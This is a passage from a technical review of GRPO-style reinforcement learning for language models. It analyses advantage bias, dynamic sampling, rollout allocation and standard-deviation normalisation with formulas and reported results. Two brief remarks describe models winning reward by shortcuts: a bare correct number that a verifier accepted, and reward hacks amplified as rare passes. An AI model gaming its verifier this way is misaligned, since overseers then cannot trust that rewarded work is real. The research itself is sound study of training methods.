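Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, object to the group average itself. They compare the mean-centred advantage with the one that a perfect baseline would give, r − p. They hold the prompt and the policy fixed, assume independent pass-or-fail rewards, and count only groups with at least one pass and one fail. Under that condition the expected group average is

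$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

For p = 0.05 and G = 8, the average pass rate in mixed groups is 0.05/0.337, or about 0.15, three times the true rate. It is this high because a mixed group of eight has at least one pass, so its average cannot be below 0.125. With groups of 64, the average falls to 0.052. Easy prompts are skewed the other way: when the true rate is 0.95, mixed groups of eight average 0.85. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO and related methods underestimate advantages on hard prompts and overestimate them on easy ones, so the model learns too little from the hard prompts.

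The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion about learning does not follow. Leave-one-out advantages give an unbiased gradient when the average runs over all groups, with ties counted as zeros. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves this for agents too, even when all the rollouts in a group face the same random events. Yang and colleagues' own formulas, rescaled from mean-centred to leave-one-out advantages, show how the accounts balance at p = 0.05 and G = 8:

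| | Advantage with a perfect baseline | Average in mixed groups | Chance that the group is mixed | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass | +0.95 | +0.95 | almost 100% | +0.95 |
| A fail | −0.05 | −0.166 | 30% | −0.05 |

A rare pass almost always lands in a mixed group, so leaving out the ties makes no difference to it. A fail in a mixed group has an advantage more than three times too negative, but 70 per cent of fails land in tied groups and have an advantage of zero. The two errors cancel exactly. (Mean-centred advantages are 7/8 of these values throughout, which is the constant factor from the previous section.)

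The first version of the paper justified the condition by arguing that tied groups cause no updates. Each tied group does produce an update of zero, but the average update has to include those zeros. The revised version states that the error is zero without the condition and calls the finding a conditional bias within mixed groups.

Yang and colleagues also propose a correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running average C of the model's accuracy over recent batches and measures the size M of the gap between C and each group's average. If the group's average is below C, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of passes by e^M and those of fails by e^(−M), and if it is above C, the two multipliers are swapped. All of these advantages are also multiplied by a constant scale factor. With C = 0.5 and one pass in eight, M is 0.375, so leaving aside the scale factor,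 the pass counts for 1.45 times as much as before and each fail for 0.69 times as much.

Adding HA-DW to three algorithms on three models raised all eighteen reported averages in mathematics and coding, by between 0.9 and 3.4 points. For GRPO on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mathematics average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, and on the MATH500 benchmark nearly all of the gain came from the hardest problems. Replacing C with a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 47.8. These results support giving more weight to rare passes on hard prompts, but they do not show that the original estimate was biased, because HA-DW would change the objective even with exact pass rates.

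### Replacing tied groups

The condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem describes training when the software discards tied groups and replaces them. Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a 2025 bundle of four changes to GRPO, calls this *dynamic sampling*. It generates a group for each prompt, discards the tied groups, and continues with other prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), dynamic sampling accounted for more of DAPO's accuracy gain than any of the other three changes.

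A similar-looking rule stays with the same prompt and draws new groups until one is mixed. The two rules have different objectives. Let m(p) be the probability that a group is mixed,

$$m(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

and let g be the gradient estimate from one group with leave-one-out advantages. Averaged over all groups, g equals ∇p(x). Tied groups add nothing to that average, so the mixed groups must supply all of it:

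$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid x, \text{mixed}] = \frac{\nabla p(x)}{m(p_x)}.$$

If the software retries each prompt until its group is mixed, this is the prompt's expected contribution to the step. The pass-rate weight is therefore w(p) = 1/m(p), which is larger for very hard and very easy prompts.

If the software refills with other prompts from the same pool, hard prompts make it into the batch less often. The share of kept groups that belong to prompt x is P(x)·m(p_x)/M, where P(x) is the probability of drawing x and M is the average of m over the training set. The expected step is then

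$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{m(p_x)}{M}\cdot\frac{\nabla p(x)}{m(p_x)} = \frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\nabla p(x)].$$

The two factors of m(p_x) cancel. A hard prompt appears less often, but its update is proportionally larger when it does. Refilling therefore multiplies the expected step by 1/M without changing the prompts' relative weights. It also multiplies all of GRPO's prompt weights by 1/M, because GRPO's normalised advantages are also zero in tied groups.

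The table compares the rules for groups of eight, taking M = 0.56 from the Big-Math estimate.

| Pass rate p | Mixed groups | w(p), ties left in | w(p), refill with other prompts | w(p), retry the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 57% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 1 | 1.8 | 12.9 |

Retrying also makes the objective depend on group size. With groups of 64, the weight at p = 0.01 falls from 12.9 to 2.1. When p is far below 1/G, m(p) is close to Gp and the weight is close to 1/(Gp), so training on those prompts raises the logarithm of the pass rate, divided by G.

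Neither rule increases the expected gradient per rollout. Refilling generates 1/M groups on average for each group it keeps, and the step grows by the same factor. Retrying a prompt with p = 0.01 takes 12.9 groups on average and multiplies the prompt's weight by 12.9. Refilling instead helps by keeping the number of mixed groups per step constant, however many ties occur, and by reducing the work of computing gradients. Comparing methods at the same number of steps favors DAPO because it has generated more rollouts by then. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma recommends dynamic sampling for mathematics but notes that it requires these extra rollouts.

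The amount of extra sampling depends on how the software collects candidate groups. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, generates groups of sixteen answers at once for twelve times as many prompts as the step needs. It keeps groups with both passing and failing answers, up to the required number, and leaves any remaining places empty. At least eleven twelfths of its rollouts never enter an update, including those from mixed groups beyond the required number.

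The derivation qualifies two criticisms of DAPO. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that discarding ties biases training towards a narrow band of medium prompts. The kept groups do come mostly from such prompts, but the filter doesn't change the prompts' relative weights in the expected gradient. It is fair to object, however, that DAPO does nothing extra for hard prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* argues that on hard prompts dynamic sampling enlarges the penalties for fails much more than the rewards for passes, so the model mainly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen. This is correct per rollout. In the example with p = 0.05, counting only mixed groups multiplies a fail's average advantage by 3.3 and leaves a pass's unchanged. But mixed groups also contain three times as large a share of passes, so the total advantages of passes and fails both grow by a factor of 3.0. The two factors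 must be equal because the advantages in every group sum to zero.

In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 one-weight prompts, the arm labelled DAPO improved the hardest quarter of prompts faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO did, but it used 3.5 times as many samples. Each prompt appears to redraw its own tied groups, so the faster improvement is what the retry rule would produce and is not evidence about refilling the batch with other prompts.

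### Giving some prompts more rollouts than others

A third approach varies the group size from prompt to prompt. If the software sets each prompt's number of rollouts before computing their rewards, leave-one-out advantages are unbiased at every group size, and varying the size affects only the noise. Most published schemes instead choose the number during sampling, using the same rewards that later enter the update. This changes how much weight the update gives to prompts at each pass rate, by an amount that can be calculated with one formula.

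The log-probability gradient s of a passing rollout averages ∇p/p, and that of a failing one averages −∇p/(1 − p). For a prompt with n rollouts and k passes, the leave-one-out update is

$$v\,(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}), \qquad v = \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)},$$

where the bars denote averages over the passes and over the fails, and v is the sample variance of the rewards. The difference in brackets averages ∇p/[p(1 − p)]. Therefore

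$$w(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[v]}{p(1-p)}.$$

With a fixed n, the sample variance averages p(1 − p) and the weight is 1. A rule that looks at the rewards before it decides to stop can push the average of v up or down. Take two simple rules that both begin with two rollouts per prompt and can add six more:

| Rule | w(p) at p = 0.05 | w(p) at p = 0.5 | Average rollouts at p = 0.05 | Average rollouts at p = 0.5 |
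|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add six if the first two agree | 1.70 | 1.48 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Add six if the first two differ | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 5 |

The first rule gives the hard prompt 15 per cent more weight than the medium one, and the second gives it 42 per cent less. Published schemes include both kinds of rule.

In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) propose AdaRoll-GRPO, which shifts rollouts towards prompts whose answers have all passed or all failed. For more than 28 per cent of the MATH training problems, a three-billion-parameter Llama model needed at least eight attempts to produce its first correct answer. AdaRoll-GRPO keeps the usual total of B × G rollouts but allocates them one at a time. After each result, it updates its estimates of the prompts' pass rates and uses a precomputed policy to choose the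 next prompt. One version of the policy maximises the smallest reward variance in the batch, and another maximises the number of prompts with at least one pass. In their illustration, four prompts share sixteen rollouts. Two prompts stop after one pass and one fail each, and the other two get five and seven rollouts. They report consistent gains over GRPO with the same number of rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, starts with eight rollouts per prompt out of a budget of sixteen. If all eight fail, the prompt gets two more at a time until one passes or the shared budget runs out. This increased the share of prompts with at least one pass by 26 per cent. AERO also discards many of the failed rollouts from groups with few passes, so it trains on about 4.6 rollouts per prompt, compared with 16 for GRPO. It used 48 per cent less total computation for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and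 47 per cent less for a seven-billion-parameter one, with equal or slightly better accuracy. The reduction comes mostly from training on fewer rollouts, since both methods have the same budget for generating them. Discarding fails can also make updates larger. If a group has one pass and seven fails, dropping six of the fails makes its expected GRPO update about 50 per cent larger, provided the software averages over the rollouts it keeps.

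AR3PO, from *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025), also samples in stages until one answer is correct. If no stage produces one, it replaces one of the failed answers with a correct answer that the model gave to the same prompt earlier in training. This guarantees a mixed group for any prompt the model has solved before, but the reused answer comes from an older version of the model.

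*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) does the opposite. Its method, VIGOR, gives every prompt a few rollouts, keeps the fraction of prompts with the highest reward variance, gives those a larger number of rollouts, and repeats until it has spent the budget. Prompts whose first rollouts all earn the same reward get no more in that step. The paper justifies this with a proof that the reward's standard deviation limits the size of a group's GRPO gradient. With VIGOR, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a target score in mathematics with 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO needed. On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer.

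Researchers have reported gains over the same baseline from schemes that favour hard prompts and from one that neglects them. Jiang and colleagues compared VIGOR with GRPO, RL-ZVP (a method for tied groups described below) and GRESO, which predicts and skips uninformative prompts. None of these methods favours hard prompts, so the results do not show whether favouring or neglecting them works better.

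Some independent evidence suggests that rescuing hard prompts can make a model worse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* sorted training problems by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts. Two Qwen mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, did better when trained on only the easy and medium problems than on the full set. In a further test, the researchers trained a model on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems. Hard problems had widely varying effects, and several left the model worse than before training. The rare passes on harmful problems often came from a shortcut. On one geometry problem, the model gave the correct number with no reasoning, and the verifier accepted it. Extra rollouts on such a prompt make a mixed group more likely, but the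 passing answer may be a lucky guess.

### Signals for tied groups

Tied groups contribute nothing only because the baseline comes from the group. With a baseline from elsewhere, each rollout in a group of eight fails would have a negative advantage. Making those fails less likely raises the pass rate on average, because the log-probability gradient of a fail averages −∇p/(1 − p). The mixed baseline of Zeng and colleagues, described in the previous section, has this effect. If 35 per cent of the baseline comes from other prompts, whose pass rates average 0.4, each rollout has an advantage of −0.14 in an all-fail group and +0.21 in an all-pass group. A constant baseline of 0.5 would also give tied groups a signal, but a noisier one on very easy and very hard prompts.

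AERO makes a similar adjustment after its extra rollouts. It replaces the group average with (passes + 1)/(rollouts + 2). With eight rollouts, this gives 0.1 if all fail and 0.9 if all pass, so every advantage before scaling is −0.1 in the first case and +0.1 in the second.

RL-ZVP gives tied groups a signal that differs from token to token. It computes the advantage from the *entropy* of the policy at each token, which is high where the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens and low where one was nearly certain. Tokens with high entropy get larger advantages, on the idea that the model made its real choices where it was uncertain. Yu and colleagues provided some support for this when they found that replacing the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy reduced accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the 5 per cent with the lowest. But entropy does not indicate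 whether a choice was good. Because the advantage depends on the token as well as the reward, the unbiasedness proof no longer applies and the objective is no longer the average pass rate.

Three papers that propose competing methods have tested RL-ZVP. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) trained two small Qwen models with RL-ZVP added to a GRPO pipeline that also replays earlier prompts.

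| Model and method | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, before training | 25.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.8B, with RL-ZVP | 29.0 | 45.8 | 50.7 |
| 0.8B, with ReLIFT | 28.1 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| 2B, before training | 45.3 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| 2B, with RL-ZVP | 47.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| 2B, with ReLIFT | 47.1 | 60.4 | 61.5 |

The gains over the untrained models include whatever GRPO and the replay contributed, so they do not measure the effect of RL-ZVP alone. The comparison with ReLIFT is more informative. ReLIFT adds ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. RL-ZVP does not need a stronger model, and it did slightly better than ReLIFT on text and video and slightly worse on images.

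*Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained on tied groups only, to isolate their signal. RL-ZVP averaged 61.3 per cent over seven benchmarks. The paper's own method, which replaces entropy with an estimate of how likely each token is to be correct, beat it by 3.2 per cent on average. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics test, RL-ZVP also needed 2.3 times as many rollouts as VIGOR to reach the target score.

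## How dividing by the standard deviation ties the objective to group size

With mean-centred advantages, every prompt's pass rate has the same weight in the average update, whatever the group size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the weight depend on both the pass rate and the group size. The pass rate has no effect on the weight in groups of two or three, a modest effect in groups of eight and a strong effect in groups of sixty-four.

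### The update from one group

Suppose k of a prompt's G rollouts pass, with at least one pass and one fail. The average reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Each pass has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ) and each fail has −k/(Gσ). Averaging the advantages times the log-probability gradients over the group gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\,\sigma}\,(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}) = \sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}),$$

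where the bars denote averages over the passes and over the fails. The last step works because k(G − k)/G² is σ². Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any model with pass-or-fail rewards, provided that the software makes one update per batch and that we leave out the KL penalty and GRPO's division by answer length.

Without the division by σ, the multiplier is σ² in place of σ. The direction is the same in both cases, towards the passes and away from the fails. For groups of eight the multipliers are:

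| Passes out of 8 | Mean-centred (σ²) | Normalised (σ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 | 3.02 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 | 2.31 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.484 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.00 |

An evenly split group has the largest multiplier with or without dividing by the standard deviation, but dividing narrows the gap between even and lopsided groups.

*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) proves that, in the average update on one prompt, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL (which divides by the group's average reward) all shift probability among the solutions that reach the correct answer in the same direction. The updates differ by a factor that depends on the pass rate. With a single training prompt, choosing between the methods would therefore only change the step size, but with many prompts it also changes how much each prompt counts.

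### The pass-rate weight at each group size

The difference in brackets averages ∇p/[p(1 − p)], as in the earlier formula for leave-one-out updates, whatever the value of k. The expected update is therefore w(p)∇p, with

$$w(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Tied groups enter the average with σ = 0.

A mixed group of two always has one pass and one fail, so σ is 0.5. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so w(p) = 1. A mixed group of three has either one pass or two, and σ is √2/3 either way. Its probability is 3p(1 − p), so w(p) = √2. At each of these group sizes, σ is the same for every mixed group, so dividing by it only rescales the learning rate. GRPO with two or three rollouts per prompt therefore maximises the average pass rate, as Dr. GRPO does.

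With four rollouts, σ can take two values: 0.433 for one or three passes and 0.5 for two. The weight becomes

$$w(p) = \sqrt3 - (2\sqrt3 - 3)\,p(1-p),$$

which is 1.62 at p = 0.5 and rises to 1.73 near 0 and 1. The objective is no longer the average pass rate, though it is still close to it.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give an equivalent formula that provides a check. For each possible number of passes among the other G − 1 rollouts, the formula takes the difference between a rollout's advantage if it passes and its advantage if it fails. The weight w(p) is the average of these differences over the possible counts. For groups of three, the difference is √2 whether none, one or both of the others pass. For groups of four, it is 1.73, 1.58, 1.58 and 1.73 when zero, one, two and three of the others pass, so the average depends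 on p.

The table gives the weight for larger groups, worked from the identity. The weight at 1 − p is the same as at p.

| Group size | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 2.03 | 2.33 | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.65 |
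| 16 | 1.93 | 2.20 | 2.85 | 3.27 | 3.73 | 3.87 |
| 64 | 1.98 | 2.28 | 3.25 | 4.34 | 6.74 | 7.94 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.59 | 10.05 | no limit |

The last column is √(G − 1), the advantage of a lone pass. When p is tiny, a group that contains any pass almost always contains exactly one. In a group of eight, that pass has an advantage of 2.65 and each fail has −0.38. *Beyond Variance* gives the same two numbers and treats the amplification of rare passes as a strength of GRPO, which its method is designed to exploit by pairing a hard prompt with an easy one. The amplification applies to any rare pass, including a reward hack. When advantages are only mean-centred, a lone pass never has an advantage above 1.

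The objective depends on the relative sizes of the weights within a row. Multiplying a whole row by a constant acts like a change in the learning rate, which Adam mostly cancels. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that the cancellation is exact for AdamW, a common variant, if there is no KL penalty and the optimiser's small stabilising constant is negligible. The factor of √2 for groups of three therefore has little effect in practice.

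If the software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation, every advantage is multiplied by √((G − 1)/G). The weight is then 0.71 for groups of two and 1.15 for groups of three, and the value near p = 0 becomes (G − 1)/√G, or 3.75 for groups of sixteen. The comparison between prompts within a row does not change.

In groups of four, a very hard or very easy prompt can have at most 1.07 times the weight of a prompt at p = 0.5. This limit rises to 1.43 times in groups of eight, twice in groups of sixteen and four times in groups of sixty-four. Increasing the group size from eight to sixty-four barely changes the weight at p = 0.5 but multiplies the weight at p = 0.01 by 2.6. An engineer who tries several group sizes with GRPO is therefore changing the objective as well as the amount of noise.

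### The arcsine objective

In a very large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is close to its true value, √(p(1 − p)), so the weight approaches

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p.$$

GRPO with very large groups therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng. Statisticians have long used the same transformation for measured proportions. The sampling error of a proportion is smaller near 0 and 1 than near 0.5, and the arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that the error is about equal everywhere.

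Under the arcsine objective, raising one prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 counts 4.2 times as much as raising another's from 0.50 to 0.51. With groups of eight samples, the first improvement counts 1.4 times as much as the second, and with groups of two or three, they count equally.

The group size G determines how low a prompt's pass rate p can be before the arcsine weight stops applying. When p is well above 1/G, groups usually contain several passes and the weight is near the arcsine limit. When p is well below 1/G, the weight levels off at √(G − 1), so differences in difficulty among those prompts hardly affect their weights. Davis and Recht show that as the small constant in GRPO's divisor grows, the objective moves back towards the plain pass rate.

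Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for the expected gradient to reach a given fraction of its limit. To reach 95 per cent, a prompt with p = 0.5 needs 11 rollouts, one with p = 0.3 needs 14, one with p = 0.1 needs 36, and one with p = 0.05 needs 69. Their approximation for a shortfall of ε is

$$G \approx \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)},$$

which gives 10 at p = 0.5 and 53 at p = 0.05, so it is too low for hard prompts, where ties are common. At the usual group size of eight, the gradient is 93 per cent of the limit at p = 0.5 and 54 per cent at p = 0.05.

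They present these figures as the number of samples a prompt needs, and conclude that a uniform group size gives too few to very hard and very easy prompts. That follows only if the goal is to optimize the arcsine objective. Someone who wants to raise the average pass rate has no reason to approach the arcsine limit, and groups of two or three already give prompts the right weights, though gradients from such small groups are noisy.

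### How much the weighting shifts in practice

The practical effect depends on how many prompts have solve rates near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculated it from the Big-Math solve rates they also used to estimate tie rates. They measured each prompt's share of the total gradient in the one-weight model, where ∇p is p(1 − p). In the large-group limit, a prompt's contribution is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and to p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO.

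| Share of the total gradient | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, large-group limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Pass rate from 0.4 to 0.6 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

The division thus raises the share of extreme prompts by a factor of 1.78. With groups of eight, the factor was only 1.19 in their simulation of one-weight prompts, which started from Big-Math's pass rates. Extreme prompts had 17.0 per cent of the gradient under GRPO and 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO. Most of the reweighting that the arcsine formula predicts therefore does not occur at commonly used group sizes.

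After 150 training steps in the same simulation, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick attribute the gap to the extra weight on hard prompts, but part of it may come from step size. At equal learning rates and G = 8, GRPO's expected update is at least 2.1 times as large as Dr. GRPO's at every pass rate, and 3.0 times as large near 0 and 1. GRPO would therefore have been ahead on hard prompts even without favouring them. The simulation also gives each prompt its own parameter, so progress on one never reduces the pass rate on another. In a language model, all prompts share the same parameters, and improving the model on some can make it worse on others.

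*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested a prediction of this kind on a trained language model, though with a reward that includes a bonus for diverse answers, which makes training settle on a mixture of two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation does not affect the mixture for groups of two. For larger groups it shifts the predicted balance by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift rises and falls with group size. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with groups of four and eight ended within 0.01 of the predictions. The finite-group calculation can therefore be accurate for a full-sized model, at least when the reward is simple enough to solve for the outcome.

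### Difficulty bias

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case against dividing by the standard deviation. They pointed out that it gives higher weights to questions that are too easy or too hard, because their rewards have a low standard deviation, and called this a question-level difficulty bias. They also objected that GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Their Dr. GRPO removes both divisions.

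The normalised gradient is biased if the objective is the average pass rate. Davis and Recht show that it is also a correct gradient of another objective, so the dispute is partly about which objective to choose. The bias also depends on group size, which the original argument leaves out, and is zero for groups of two and three.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH dataset. Dr. GRPO kept reasoning performance at the same level and made wrong answers substantially shorter. But the experiment removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation together, and removing the length division should shorten wrong answers on its own, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation.

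*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested the changes separately by training a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. The variant without either division scored 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, against 52.6 for standard GRPO. The differences were about as large as the spread between random seeds. Every variant was still improving after 80 steps, so a difference could still appear with longer training.

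In *Part I* of a review of training techniques, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 base models with four and eight billion parameters, using eight rollouts per prompt. In one comparison, they removed the standard deviation from a method that computes it over the whole batch. This made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all rewards were the same and the divisor became very small, but made little difference on hard problems. A batch-wide divisor scales every prompt equally, however, so removing it changes the size of the steps but not the relative weighting of prompts.

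The other comparison does test the weighting. Every run subtracted the group's average, then divided by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch. Dividing by the batch's did clearly better, which supports GRPO's critics because it keeps the scale normalised while removing the extra weight on extreme prompts.

### The division as an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division with a different argument, based on *curvature*, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot, so a standard rule in optimisation sets the step size to the inverse of the curvature. If curvature differs between prompts, the step size should differ too.

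They prove that, in a simplified model, the curvature of a prompt's pass rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). The curvature is therefore low for very easy and very hard prompts, so training can take longer steps on them. Since a step may move the weights to where the curvature is higher, they also bound the curvature over the whole region a GRPO step can reach. That bound is a constant times √(p(1 − p)), which is the quantity GRPO divides by in the large-group limit.

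From this, Ge and colleagues derive limits on how slowly training can converge. GRPO's limit is the unnormalised method's limit multiplied by a factor of 2.5 times the reward's standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore improves the guarantee when that average is below 0.4, which puts the factor below 1. In training runs on GSM8K, the factor ended at 0.28 on the easy part and 0.45 on the hard part. It was already below 1 early on, when the methods performed equally well, so they call a factor below 1 necessary but not sufficient for a visible gain.

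The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, that training uses the exact gradient and pass rate, and that updates on one prompt do not affect any other. The last assumption rules out the conflict between prompts that worries the critics. If prompts do not interact, training can maximise each pass rate separately, and a prompt's weight changes only how fast its pass rate rises. If prompts compete for the same model parameters, the weight also determines which prompts improve at the expense of others. Ge and colleagues found that gradients from different prompts were nearly perpendicular at the start of training but increasingly aligned or opposed later. The adaptive-step account therefore fits the early part of a run best.

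Assuming an exact pass rate also matters, because it amounts to assuming an infinite group. Under that assumption, the step size can grow without limit as p approaches zero. With eight rollouts, 1/σ lies between 2.0 and 3.0 for mixed groups, so in any one step the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of 1.5.

Their experiments nevertheless favour the division at small scale. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with groups of eight, using three seeds and the learning rate that suited the unnormalised method best. Final accuracy was:

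| Divisor | GSM8K, easy part | GSM8K, hard part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The top two rows differ only in whether the divisor varies between prompts, and the group version scores 1.1 to 2.6 points higher. This contradicts the result on Qwen3 base models, where the batch version did better with the same number of rollouts per prompt. The two studies differ in their models and training data, and neither explains the other's finding.

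For a seven-billion-parameter model that already solved 68 per cent of its training problems, the three methods ended at 85.9, 85.4 and 86.1 per cent, too close to rank. Ge and colleagues argue that this happened because few prompts still produced mixed groups, and those prompts had similar pass rates and therefore similar divisors. On a harder training set, the group version beat the batch version by about 2 points and no division by about 6, but that comparison rests on one run and a small benchmark.

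They also propose a method that keeps the long steps without changing the objective. It picks each prompt with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, then divides by that standard deviation. A hard prompt is picked less often but gets more weight, and in the exact version these effects cancel to give the gradient of the average pass rate. The practical version, which estimates the standard deviations from past groups, reached 87.1 per cent in the seven-billion-parameter test. This was one point higher than without division, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds.

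Davis and Recht doubt that either approach is better in general. If a model can learn to solve every prompt, all these objectives have the same optimum, a pass rate of 1 everywhere. They compare the choice to that between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one varies by task, and they see no reason to prefer anything to the plain pass rate. The experiments so far fit that view, because the sign of the effect changes between studies and most gaps are a few points. A sharper test would be to train with and without the division at several group sizes. For pass-or-fail rewards, the formula predicts equal results at two and three rollouts, once the learning rates match, and a difference that appears at four and grows with group size.

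### Graded and combined rewards

All of this applies to pass-or-fail rewards. When a reward model gives scores on a continuous scale, the division also erases the size of the differences within a group. Four answers scored 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 get the same normalised advantages, from −1.34 to +1.34, as four answers scored 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. In groups of two, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference.

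If the small differences are mostly noise in the scores, GRPO gives that noise full weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left out the division for this reason when they trained Llama models on chat prompts with scores for quality and diversity (*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*). *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a prompt's normalised gradient, which is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. The bound also contains a separate noise term and is zero when that term is zero, so its size depends on how noisy the reward is.

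Leaving out the division can also harm training. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, standard GRPO produced the right format 76 per cent of the time and reached an average accuracy of 30.2 per cent. Without the division, accuracy was 29.3 per cent and the model never produced the right format, although it had done so 5 per cent of the time before training. The paper's method, which normalises each reward separately, reached 81 per cent on format and 32.8 per cent on accuracy. With several rewards, the divisor affects which of them the model learns to earn, so results from pass-or-fail mathematics are not enough to decide whether to keep it.

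## Objectives built to change with the number of samples

GRPO's objective depends on the group size as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Some newer methods create this dependence on purpose, so that extra rollouts change the objective as well as reduce noise. The group size also limits which objectives these methods can optimize.

### What a group of G rollouts can target

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, proves this limit for rules that use only the number of passes. Suppose K of a prompt's G rollouts pass, and the update is the sum of their log-probability gradients, multiplied by some function f of K:

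$$f(K)\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i s_i.$$

A rollout contributes only if it passes. In that case K = 1 + M, where M is the number of passes among the other G − 1 rollouts. Since M is independent of the rollout itself, the expected contribution is E[f(1 + M)]∇p. Adding up the G contributions gives the pass-rate weight

$$w(p) = \sum_{m=0}^{G-1} G\,f(m+1)\binom{G-1}{m}p^m(1-p)^{G-1-m}.$$

This is a polynomial in p of degree at most G − 1. The same bound holds if failed samples also have advantages, because the formula of Davis and Recht in the previous section averages over the same possible values of M.

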